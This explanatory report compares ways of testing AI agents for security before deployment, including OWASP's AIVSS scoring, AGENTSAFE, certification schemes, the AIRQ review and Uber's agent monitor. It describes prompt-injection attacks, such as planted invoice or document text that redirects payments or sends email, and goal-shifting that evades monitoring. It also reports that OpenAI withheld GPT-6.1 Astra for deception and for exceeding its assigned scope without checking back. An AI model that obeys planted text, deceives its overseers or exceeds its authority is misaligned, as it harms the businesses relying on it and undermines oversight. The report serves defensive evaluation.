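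The assessor starts with the flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for ordinary software. CVSS also runs from 0 to 10. It reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to take part, and how much damage follows. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which rates damage to connected systems separately from damage to the flawed system. This matters for agents because their tools can spread a problem to other systems.

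OWASP argues that the same flaw is worse in an agent than in passive software. A database flaw in a reporting tool is dangerous, but an agent with that flaw might also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. The assessor therefore scores ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). The table shows OWASP's scores for a long-running online assistant, one of its worked examples, and scores for the invoice agent under the same rules.

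| Factor | What earns a full point | OWASP's assistant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on live systems without human approval | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool use | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Decides from a wide range of signals around it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak guardrails | 1 | 0.5 |
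| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 6.5 | 4.0 |

Two formulas turn these numbers into a score:

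- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has a working demonstration, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The first two values are close because many attacks on agents are plain text, which attackers can reuse with little skill. If the company's own testers succeed in hijacking the agent, that counts as a working demonstration.

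The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Assessors should use 1.00 unless they can show that the defences work.

In OWASP's example, an attacker gradually shifts the assistant's goal over many exchanges until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the monitoring. The attack is difficult and the direct damage is small, so the CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP assumes a working demonstration and no effective defences:

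- uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

AIVSS rates scores below 4.0 as Low, from 4.0 as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. The flaw has therefore moved from Low to High, and about 70% of its score comes from the uplift. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because patching the flaw alone would barely lower the risk.

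### False precision

The assistant's score of 7.1 depends on a series of judgements, and small changes to them can change its severity rating. OWASP gave the assistant a full point for self-modification because the attack makes it update its own goal. Under OWASP's scoring rules, however, an agent gets a full point if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point if it can change only its prompts or settings. An assessor who followed that wording would score the assistant 6.7, which is Medium.

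The formula also gives all ten factors equal weight. If the flaw in the invoice agent has a CVSS score of 6.0, the factors in the table give it an AIVSS score of 7.6. If the company then lets the agent release payments without approval, the autonomy factor rises from 0 to 1 and the AIVSS score becomes 7.9. Both scores are rated High, even though the company has removed the last check that could stop an attacker from taking its money. An assessor could also raise the CVSS score to reflect the change, but that would require another judgement.

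The mitigation factor, which reflects the assessor's rating of the defences, can outweigh everything else in the score. No flaw can score above 6.7 if the defences are rated strong, or above 8.3 if they are rated partial. A company that blocks release for any High or Critical flaw could therefore pass every flaw by too generously rating its defences as strong. OWASP requires evidence for a strong rating, and it calls the 0.67 multiplier for that rating provisional until companies report how well their defences work in practice.

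With no defences assumed, the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated Critical and three High, whereas their CVSS scores range from Low to Critical. This may be because the examples describe serious flaws, but a scale that puts most findings in its top category is little help in deciding what to fix first.

OWASP acknowledges part of this objection. It says that the distance between 5 and 6 need not equal the distance between 9 and 10, that nobody should average the scores, and that 9.4 and 9.7 should have the same priority. But it treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because the two scores fall in different bands. As in the assistant example, half a point on one factor can be enough to move a finding into a different band.

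OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and presents the result as outside support for the framework, but those contributors helped to write it. They ranked access control violations as the most severe risk and placed manipulation of an agent's goals near the top, although the worked example for goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten. The score and the ranking aren't strictly comparable, because the example describes one incident and the contributors rated a whole category. Their average ratings differed by at most 31% of the available range, which may mean that the risks are closely connected, as OWASP suggests, or that the contributors couldn't easily tell them apart.

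The best argument for AIVSS is that companies have to make these judgements anyway. With no set method, a manager may call a flaw "medium" and not record why. An AIVSS assessment records what the assessor believed about autonomy, memory and defences, so a colleague can challenge a particular entry. The company can also use the entries to find possible repairs. On the invoice agent, for example, long-term memory contributes a full point, so the company could ask whether the agent needs it. These benefits come mainly from the written breakdown and would remain if OWASP dropped the decimal scores. OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees instead of numbers.

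OWASP's survey did not check whether different assessors would give the same flaw the same score. The formula also omits the measured attack success rate, so two hijackings with the same inputs get the same score even if one works every time and the other once in 200 attempts. The company therefore needs to consider the success rate alongside the severity score.

### AGENTSAFE's path from risks to a release decision

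A release gate is a condition that an agent must meet before its owner deploys it. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) of IBM propose a way to derive this condition from the agent's own risks. Their framework covers the agent's whole life, including monitoring after release, and has three stages before deployment.

The team first builds a risk register by listing everything the agent can do and matching each capability to the risks it creates, using MIT's catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. For a medical agent, one entry links access to patient records with the risk of leaking them in a summary. Another links the connection to insurers' systems with the risk that planted instructions make the agent misreport a patient's eligibility. The team also uses the register to set the agent's restrictions. Software enforces a rule about tool use for each risk, and a person must approve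 the most dangerous actions.

The team then turns the register into a scenario bank, a set of repeatable tests. For an agent that trades shares, one scenario might plant text intended to increase the size of a trade, and another might test whether a chain of tool calls can extract confidential market data. The bank also covers fairness, reliability and other subjects outside security.

Finally, the team runs the scenarios and records measurements such as how long the system took to detect the problem, whether it contained it, and how much harm remained. Khan and colleagues combine these into a Risk Coverage Score, meant to measure how fully the agent's restrictions address the risks in the register.

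This design is strong because it ties every test to a known risk and should cover every risk in the register. An auditor could pick any of them and ask for the result. But a risk missing from the register will have no scenario, so a high score may partly reflect a short register. The combined score is also a poor basis for a release decision by itself. Khan and colleagues give no formula or pass mark for it, and good results on 20 minor risks could hide a failure on the one that involves moving money.

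There is little evidence that AGENTSAFE works. Khan and colleagues list their contributions as a framework, an evaluation method and a set of controls, and use the medical and trading agents as illustrations. To show that the gate improves security, someone would have to count the successful attacks on agents that passed it and on similar agents that had not gone through it.

The invoice company can still borrow the structure and set a separate condition for each serious risk. It might refuse release if any test produces a draft to an account that isn't on the supplier record, but accept distorted summaries in up to 5% of attempts. It should write these conditions down before it sees the results, because a team that has already announced a launch date can easily decide that 12 bad drafts in 2,400 is close enough to zero.

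### The model OpenAI held back

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

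These grounds concern the model's own conduct, not whether an outsider could hijack it, so the decision isn't evidence of how well GPT-6.1 Astra resisted prompt injection. OpenAI had reported the two subjects separately for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that the model resisted jailbreaks better. A later model could improve on one and get worse on the other, so a company needs a gate for each.

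GPT-6 Astra had raised a different concern, and OpenAI handled it differently. The *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI released it on 3 September with stronger protections, and Campus Technology reports that not every user gets all of its hacking abilities. Limiting access makes sense when the danger is what some users might do with a model, but it helps less when the model misreports its own work, because that affects every user.

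Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A similar concern arises on a smaller scale inside any company, because the team that built an agent usually wants to launch it. OWASP suggests dividing the responsibility between a senior board, which decides what kinds of agent the company will permit, and a separate committee, which rates each agent's risk as high, moderate or low. Agents with higher risk ratings get more testing, and the decision may go back to the board. The invoice company is probably too small for two committees, but it could require approval from someone who neither built the agent nor promised it to anyone.

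### After a failed test

Removing a permission is usually the most reliable response, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. If the payment tool had accepted only the account on the supplier record, the 12 successful attempts would have produced errors instead of drafts. However, a supplier who really had changed banks would have to wait for an employee to update the record. Removing a tool the agent doesn't need has no drawback.

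When the agent does need the power that the attacker misused, the company can add an approval step. Khan and colleagues propose showing the approver the proposed action, the reason for it and its likely effect, and recording how often approvers overrule the agent. A very low rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that approvers have stopped reading. To find out which, the company can plant wrong accounts in some drafts and see whether approvers catch them. The invoice agent already has an approver, so a second signature on changed accounts would probably help more than another general approval.

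The team may prefer to fix the agent, for example by rewording the prompt, adding a filter or choosing another model. The team then has to rerun the old attacks, run new ones aimed at the fix, and check that the agent still processes clean invoices.

Refusing release is right when a serious attack still works and no restriction would stop it without making the agent useless. A company can also release only part of the agent. If the payment attacks kept succeeding, the invoice agent could be released with permission to read invoices and look up suppliers, while employees still drafted the payments. If managers accept a remaining risk instead, the record should name the person who accepted it.

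### When a change calls for a new test

OWASP recommends a new assessment after any material change to the agent's models, tools, memory or connections, after a significant change in known attacks, and at regular intervals. It also warns that two changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. An agent that gains access to private files one month and an email tool the next can then leak those files by email.

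Repeating the whole evaluation after every edit would be too slow, so the amount of testing should depend on the change. For the invoice agent, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Change | What to do before it goes live |
|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Run the stored attacks and the clean invoices |
| New model, or a new version of the current one | Do the same, then run adaptive attacks |
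| New tool, permission or source of data | Update the threat model, write tests for the new route, then run the full set |
| Longer or differently organised memory | Test whether text from one invoice affects later ones |
| New approval screen or routine | Repeat the test with accountants and planted errors |
| New kind of attack reported elsewhere | Add it to the stored attacks, even if the agent has not changed |

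A company that rents its model should also run the stored attacks on a fixed schedule, in case the supplier changes something without notice.

### OWASP's regression harness

In software development, a "regression" is the return of a fault that developers had already fixed. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is free software for catching regressions in agents after a change to the prompt, model, tools, memory or approval routine. "Harness" here means the testing software, not the harness that runs the agent. The project is in OWASP's Incubator, the stage for new projects. Its leader, Mert Satilmaz, also founded the security company SecPortal, according to SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* (2026).

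A test is a short file containing the user's request, the untrusted text the agent will read, the tools it may and may not use, and the checks to apply. The software sends the request and text to the agent, records its messages and tool calls, and reports whether each check passed. Because the file doesn't refer to a particular model, the team can run it unchanged after switching suppliers.

The four checks in version 0.1.0 look for forbidden tool calls, a changed goal, marked secrets that appear in the record, and messages to recipients who are not on an approved list. OWASP supplies two small demonstration agents, one built to fail and one built to pass. Both receive a document to summarise that contains a planted instruction to send an email. The vulnerable agent sends the email and fails, while the hardened agent makes no tool calls and passes. The demonstration confirms that the checks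 work on a simple case, but it doesn't show how many faults the software would catch in a real company.

The software can also stop a release automatically if the team turns on an optional setting that makes a failed check raise an error. By default, the program ends normally even when an agent fails a check, so a release system that looks only for an error will let the agent through. Even with this setting on, a test whose result is "not run" raises no error. This can easily happen, because one of the sample tests includes a check for leaked secrets that the developers haven't written yet.

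The goal check compares the expected goal with the one that the agent under test reports, so a hijacked agent that reported the right goal would pass. The tool check, like AgentDojo's tool filter, would miss an attack that changes only the account number, so the invoice team would have to add its own account check.

OWASP says the project is not a benchmark or a replacement for threat modelling, and does not guarantee that an agent which passes is secure. The project can repeat only stored attacks, and one pass is weak evidence even for those. In the worse of the invoice agent's two failing cases, the attack succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If that weakness returned and the attack succeeded at the same rate, a single run would miss it 55% of the time, and five runs would miss it about 5% of the time. In the other case, the attack succeeded in three of 20 attempts, so the team would need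 19 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to about 5%.

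## How enterprises use the frameworks

The invoice company uses its tests to make one decision about one agent that it built itself. Other organisations use the same frameworks to assess agents they buy, answer questions from their own customers and check agents after release. Many of the public accounts of these uses come from companies that sell agents, audits or security products.

### Four uses

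NVIDIA and the AI security vendor Lakera tested AIRA, a research assistant that NVIDIA built in-house. Some attacks still succeeded after the team changed AIRA's prompt, so anyone approving it for release would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

Enterprises can't test every model or supplier, so they start with other people's results. The Cloud Security Alliance says it created its RiskRubric ratings after security teams reported that engineers were waiting for approvals and that risk decisions amounted to guesswork. A published grade lets a team drop weak candidates early. The Alliance's account doesn't establish that teams who used the ratings chose safer models.

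Suppliers also use the frameworks to answer customers and auditors. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, announced that the company was among the first to earn the Alliance's Level 2 certification for AI. Customers can cite the certification in their own supplier reviews, but it is weaker evidence about a particular attack. An audit of how Microsoft manages AI can't establish whether Copilot would resist another email like the one in EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that had become public only months earlier.

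A test result can also be a baseline for monitoring. Ada, which sells customer service agents, holds a certification called AIUC-1 that involves quarterly red teaming, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*. If an attack fails one quarter and succeeds the next, the supplier knows something has changed, even if nobody meant to change the agent's security. The comparison only works if testers repeat some attacks.

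### What AIUC-1 certification involves

AIUC-1 is a private, voluntary scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the controls map to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list, so a team that already uses either vocabulary can relate its findings to the controls.

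As the Cloud Security Alliance describes the process, AIUC first helps the supplier fix gaps in its policies, working practices and technology. It then attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful output. An audit firm reviews the evidence that the supplier meets the standard. Sensiba, which sells these audits and has provisional accreditation, says that the auditor examines production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

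The full audit takes place once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The standard also changes every quarter, so two suppliers with current certificates may have met different editions.

The thousands of prompts cover many subjects besides hijacking, so a buyer should ask how many were attempts to hijack the agent and whether the testers revised the attacks that failed.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC combines several roles. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, and the supplier chooses which one to hire. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The auditors also do more than examine. Schellman, the first accredited firm,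 lists certification guidance among its services, alongside evidence collection and reporting.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is reasonable when AIUC has insured the agent and the policy covers the loss. It is weaker when AIUC hasn't insured the certified agent, or when the loss falls on a customer who can't claim under the policy. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises "credible, independent evidence", but BSI sells the audit, and a buyer should also ask how independent the technical tests are.

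AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to submit. A supplier might have an agent certified that reads invoices and drafts payments, then sell the invoice company a version that also edits supplier records. To find out whether the certificate covers that version, the company would need the list of tools, model versions and data flows that the auditor examined. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and to check the testing behind the safety and society controls, because a supplier can satisfy some of them with documents alone.

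### The Cloud Security Alliance's certificates and grades

The Alliance's programme for AI services, STAR for AI, relies more on documents and audits. At Level 1, a supplier completes a questionnaire about how its service meets the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance measures. No outside auditor takes part. Software checks the answers if the supplier wants an additional badge called Valid-AI-ted. Level 2 requires an outside auditor and builds on an existing type of audit: ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, or SOC 2 for a service company's controls.

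The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the certification, which makes it harder for a supplier to list one it hasn't earned. The Alliance lists the results in a public registry that also displays AIUC-1 certifications such as Ada's, so entries in the registry can rest on very different evidence.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Attacks on the agent |
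|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an accredited auditor | Controls, and how the agent behaves under attack | Every quarter |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier | Its own answers to a questionnaire | None described |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | Software | The same answers | None described |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outside auditor | An ISO or SOC 2 audit, extended to AI controls | None described |

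The last column follows the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. A supplier may well test its agent with attacks while preparing for an audit, but a buyer can't tell from the badge whether it did. ISO certificates normally last three years, with annual check audits, which is slow for products whose models change every few months.

The original version of RiskRubric, launched in September 2025, rates only models. It combines automated red teaming with public information to give each model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. It covered more than 40 models at launch.

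An extension to agents was still a draft in March 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) followed on 4 June and covers agents and the MCP servers that connect them to tools. Four days later, Catteddu (2026) promised in *RiskRubric Updates* that the new platform would arrive in the third quarter, but no launch announcement appears to have followed by early December. It is also unclear whether the platform would cover agents from the start, because the feature list in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* includes MCP servers but not agents.

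The new version would replace the "Reputation" part of the score with "Excessive Agency", which measures whether a system stays within its limits. This is a clear improvement for agents, since a famous supplier can still sell one that does too much. Security would count for 20% of the score, down from 25%, and the other five parts for 16% each. In a simple weighted average, a system with zero for security and full marks elsewhere would score 80 out of 100. An agent's actual score might differ, because the Alliance plans to adjust the weights for each type of system. Still, a buyer worried about hijacking should look at the security result before the grade.

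Several companies would run the tests, beginning with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each must keep its raw results for audit, get stable scores when it repeats a test, and disclose when it is scoring its own products. A confidence index would rise with the number of companies that had tested a system. More testers would justify more confidence if they used different attacks, but three using the same outdated templates could all reach the same wrong answer. Tumeryk also has a conflict of interest. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that its chief executive co-wrote the concept paper, so the company helped design the method it will apply.

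### Did only 11% of agents survive?

In June 2026, Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) had made a similar claim six days earlier. Both articles are about the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents in which the reviewers did not give any of the agents a hostile document.

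The review appears in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026). All three authors list Adversa AI among their affiliations, and the company leads the project. They describe the report as independent and vendor-neutral, but Adversa AI sells red teaming and runtime security for agents, so it benefits when buyers worry about agent security. Vassilev of NIST and Huang of the Cloud Security Alliance contributed, but their participation doesn't make the review an official assessment by either organisation.

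For the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), AI software collected public documents about each agent, such as the supplier's pages, records of known flaws and published research. It then scored the agent, and further AI reviewers checked the scores against the evidence. People examined the flagged results and approved the final set. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, which describes the project, says that AIRQ is not a penetration test, an audit or a certification.

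Each agent has an attack surface score out of 10, for how easily an attacker could compromise it, and a defence score out of 15. These two scores determine which of four groups the agent belongs to. A third score, "blast radius", measures how much damage a compromised agent could do.

| Group | Attack surface | Defence | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
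| Tight Operators | Under 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Under 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Under 5 | Under 7 | 16% |

The 11% are the Fortified Leaders. Another 33% of agents meet the same defence threshold but are easier to protect because they expose less to attackers, so 44% count as well defended by AIRQ's own standard. Several tools for managing computer infrastructure missed the top group only because their attack surface was slightly too small, which a company that wants a safe agent has no reason to count against them.

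Being in the top group also doesn't mean that an agent would survive a hostile document. Neelou and colleagues found the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) in 98 of the 100 agents, so at least nine of the 11 Fortified Leaders must have it. They argue that one hostile document is enough to compromise such an agent. The report's wording therefore encouraged the headline, but the 11% figure doesn't support the claim that those agents would survive or that the other 89% would fail.

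The defence scores also depend heavily on what suppliers publish. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that a control can earn full marks only if outsiders can verify it, and that reviewers score each agent's default settings. A closed product with strong but undisclosed defences will therefore score badly, as will one whose best protections a customer has to switch on. The threshold of 7 out of 15 is fairly low, since an agent could reach it with no isolation at all if it did well enough on the other four kinds of defence.

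A separate overall score is easy to misread. It combines the three scores as follows, where *A* is attack surface, *B* is blast radius and *D* is defence:

AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D* ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (*A* + 5)

At a defence score of 7, the formula reduces to the blast radius, *B*. An agent that could do little damage, with a blast radius of 2, would score 2 overall, which AIRQ's reading guide labels "Critical Risk". An agent with the same defences and a blast radius of 8 would score 8, which counts as "Minimal Risk". Adversa AI designed the score to reward capability that comes with adequate defences, so a buyer who reads it as a safety rating could prefer the more dangerous of two equally defended agents.

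Some of the report's other findings need similar care. Neelou and colleagues say that sandboxing cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, but they ran no attacks, so the figure comes from their scores and not from a measured fall in successful attacks. They also find almost no correlation between a supplier's certifications and its agent's defences once monitoring is excluded, and conclude that certifications such as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover the company instead of the agent. This contradicts their own methodology, which describes AIUC-1 as specific to agents and backed by quarterly adversarial tests.

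In the review's sample of 100 agents, chosen to represent ten product types, public evidence of strong default protection was often missing. Public evidence supported only 17% of the credit that AIRQ gave for defences. Because the sample was not random, the review's percentages don't estimate the share of safe agents on the market, but they give buyers good reason to ask suppliers which protections are on by default and which tests confirm that they work.

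### Towards common practice

Governments have mostly issued voluntary guidance. In January 2026, NIST asked developers and researchers for evidence through a request for information, which imposed no duties on them. In February, it started its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agent security and identity. In October, it published voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, and in November, a draft taxonomy of attacks, which is also voluntary.

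A related NIST project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, could have more effect on companies' daily work. It adapts SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, to single agents and groups of agents. In a personal blog post from June, *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, Vaughan (2026) expected publication between late 2026 and 2027. Under the catalogue's existing rule on least privilege, the invoice agent would have a login that can draft payments but not release them. SP 800-53 is mandatory for US federal agencies' systems but voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires it.

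Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls and tests, and tell users what they are responsible for. The framework is voluntary, though existing laws still apply to a company whose agent causes harm. It covers much more than attacks, so an organisation that adopts it still needs a threat model and a test suite to evaluate an agent's security.

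The Open Secure AI Alliance plans to share findings. Joining such a group is also voluntary. Sharing could save companies from each having to discover the same weakness, especially where public test suites are limited. A company would still need private and adaptive tests in addition to the shared ones.

Voluntary schemes can become compulsory in practice for a small supplier if a large customer accepts only suppliers with AIUC-1 certification or a STAR listing. This gives suppliers a reason to improve, but also to define the certified agent narrowly and hire an undemanding auditor.

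### How use goes wrong

RiskRubric tests a model without the invoice company's payment tool, saved notes or supplier database, so an A for the model does not mean that the company's agent deserves an A. One reason Catteddu gives for extending the ratings is that a review of the model alone leaves much of the system unexamined.

Buying a finished agent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Neelou and colleagues found that platforms for building voice and customer service agents often had strong defences, but the agents that customers built on them did not inherit those defences. They recommend scoring a product once as the supplier ships it and again as the customer has configured it. A tester could similarly run attacks with optional features, such as memory and extra connections, switched off and then on. The company could compare the results to see how much those features weaken security.

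A checklist can also show that a control exists without showing that it works. The invoice company can truthfully say that a person approves every payment, even if its accountant approves everything within two seconds. Software that checks the questionnaire might find the answer complete and consistent, but it can't check how the accountant reviews payments. Neelou and colleagues describe guardrails that detect an attack without blocking it, and protections that a user can turn off with one setting, both of which would pass a checklist. They advise buyers to ask for red-team results in which the control stopped an attack, and to treat "detected but not blocked" as a failure. AIRQ also relies on documents, so part of this criticism applies to it. Its creators say they want later editions to use more evidence that controls work.

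An approval can also become outdated when the agent changes. Suppose a vendor's invoice agent passes its audit in January. The vendor changes the model in March, and in April a customer connects the agent to its email so that it can answer suppliers' questions. The quarterly retest may catch a weakness in the new model, but it probably won't cover the email connection, which exists only in the customer's copy. The agent now has a direct way to send private data out, while the vendor's website still shows the January certificate.

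Small changes are harder to notice. Neelou and colleagues describe teams adding connections and exceptions to automated workflows one at a time until nobody understands everything the agent can reach. Users also weaken approval steps when they click "always allow" to save time. An agent's deployment approval should therefore lapse when its tested configuration changes and remain lapsed until someone has done the appropriate retest. Neelou and colleagues would also give each agent a named owner from the team that can revoke its access, since the team that chose the agent may be unable or reluctant to switch it off.

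## How pre-deployment evaluation compares with other methods

A supplier could try to reassure the invoice company with a report on the model's hacking ability, the results of a penetration test or a description of its monitoring software. None of these establishes whether text in an invoice can change the account on a draft payment.

### Tests with similar names

The US government has a programme for testing how well AI models can hack. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of this ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.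 The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and doesn't clearly define which closed models count as state of the art. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) explains that only participating companies receive the details, so outsiders can't check them. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

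In these tests the model is the attacker, whereas in a hijacking test it is the target. The results are still somewhat relevant to a threat model, because a hijacked agent that can run any code could do more damage if its model is good at hacking. Hacking skill would add little to the damage the invoice agent could do, since it can only look up suppliers and draft payments.

Other tests cover agents that do security work. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes 127 tasks about logins and access rights in an invented company. In one, the agent has to match personnel records with cloud logins to find former employees who can still get into the company's Amazon cloud accounts. The company comes in three sizes, from about 75 to 2,000 employees. Its data doesn't change between runs, so each task has a known answer, and two AI judges from different providers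 grade the agent against it.

Capability benchmarks measure how well an agent performs tasks that involve no attacker, so an agent with a perfect score might still obey an instruction hidden in the name of a shared file. The invoice company could use a security agent to find out which employees can edit supplier records, which it needs to know for its threat model. It would then need to test the security agent for hijacking too.

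Products that protect agents need their own kind of test, because the tester has to separate the product's effect from the model's. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, published a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* in June 2026. Under the draft, an attack normally counts only if it works with the product switched off. If the model refuses the attacker's instruction unaided, the tester records the refusal but gives the product no credit.

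Suppose the invoice company buys a filter and tries 100 attacks. Without the filter, the model ignores 90 of them and follows ten. The filter blocks six of those ten, so four succeed. A pre-deployment evaluation would report an attack success rate of 4%, since the company mainly cares whether a bad draft appears. AMTSO's method would report that the filter blocked six out of ten attacks, or 60%. The 60% figure is more useful if the company later switches to a model that follows 50 of the same attacks. If the filter still blocked 60% of them, 20 would succeed.

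AMTSO also wants testers to check for false alarms using legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data, and to report them separately. A product gets credit for stopping an attack at any stage, so blocking the payment counts as much as catching the invoice. Security vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure contributed to the draft, as did the test laboratory AV-TEST, so some companies helped write rules for testing their own products. The draft warns that results may not carry over to a different model or agent.

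### Penetration testing

In a conventional penetration test, specialists try to break into a company's systems with its permission, usually within an agreed scope and a fixed number of days. When testing the invoice agent, they might try to open the approval screen without a password, steal the payment login from the server or change a supplier record through a flaw in the database software. Any of these attacks would let a thief redirect money without fooling the model, and a hijacking test that starts with an emailed invoice would miss them.

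Penetration tests and agent evaluations also lead to different repairs. In a classic database attack, someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat everything from the form as data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre distinguishes prompt injection from such attacks because a language model has no equivalent way to enforce the separation between data and instructions. A penetration tester can therefore often confirm that a flaw is gone, but a tester who rewords an agent's system prompt can usually confirm only that attacks succeed less often.

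Some penetration testers now attack agents too, so the company should read the scope of the test before it relies on the report. If the scope includes the web application and the servers but not the text that the agent reads, a clean result is not evidence that the agent resists hijacking.

### Detection at Uber

Both kinds of test end before the agent starts work. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor agents on its employees' computers. When the paper was written, the system had run for more than ten months, had reached over 7,200 machines and was handling more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

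Once an hour, software on each machine collects the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. Ordinary security software records files and network traffic but not the user's requests, which often reveal an attack. For example, an agent asked to summarize a support ticket might read a login key and contact an outside address. A cheap AI model screens every session and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can look up the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies.

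The researchers tested the system on a benchmark they built, with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. The system caught 28 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. Three other detectors caught 17, 9 and 8 attacks, with 34, 30 and 40 false alarms respectively. The benchmark may have favoured the system, since the same team designed both. The system's two AI models are also now old.

The first screening step causes some of the missed attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the stronger model, the detection rate rose to about 80%, but two false alarms appeared and the cost per task rose by 29%. They chose to miss more attacks because even a low false alarm rate would produce many false alarms at Uber's scale. The detector with 40 false alarms flagged 15% of harmless tasks, or about 1,500 in every 10,000 harmless sessions. Uber's detector raised no false alarms on 260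 harmless tasks, but its true rate could still be about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day.

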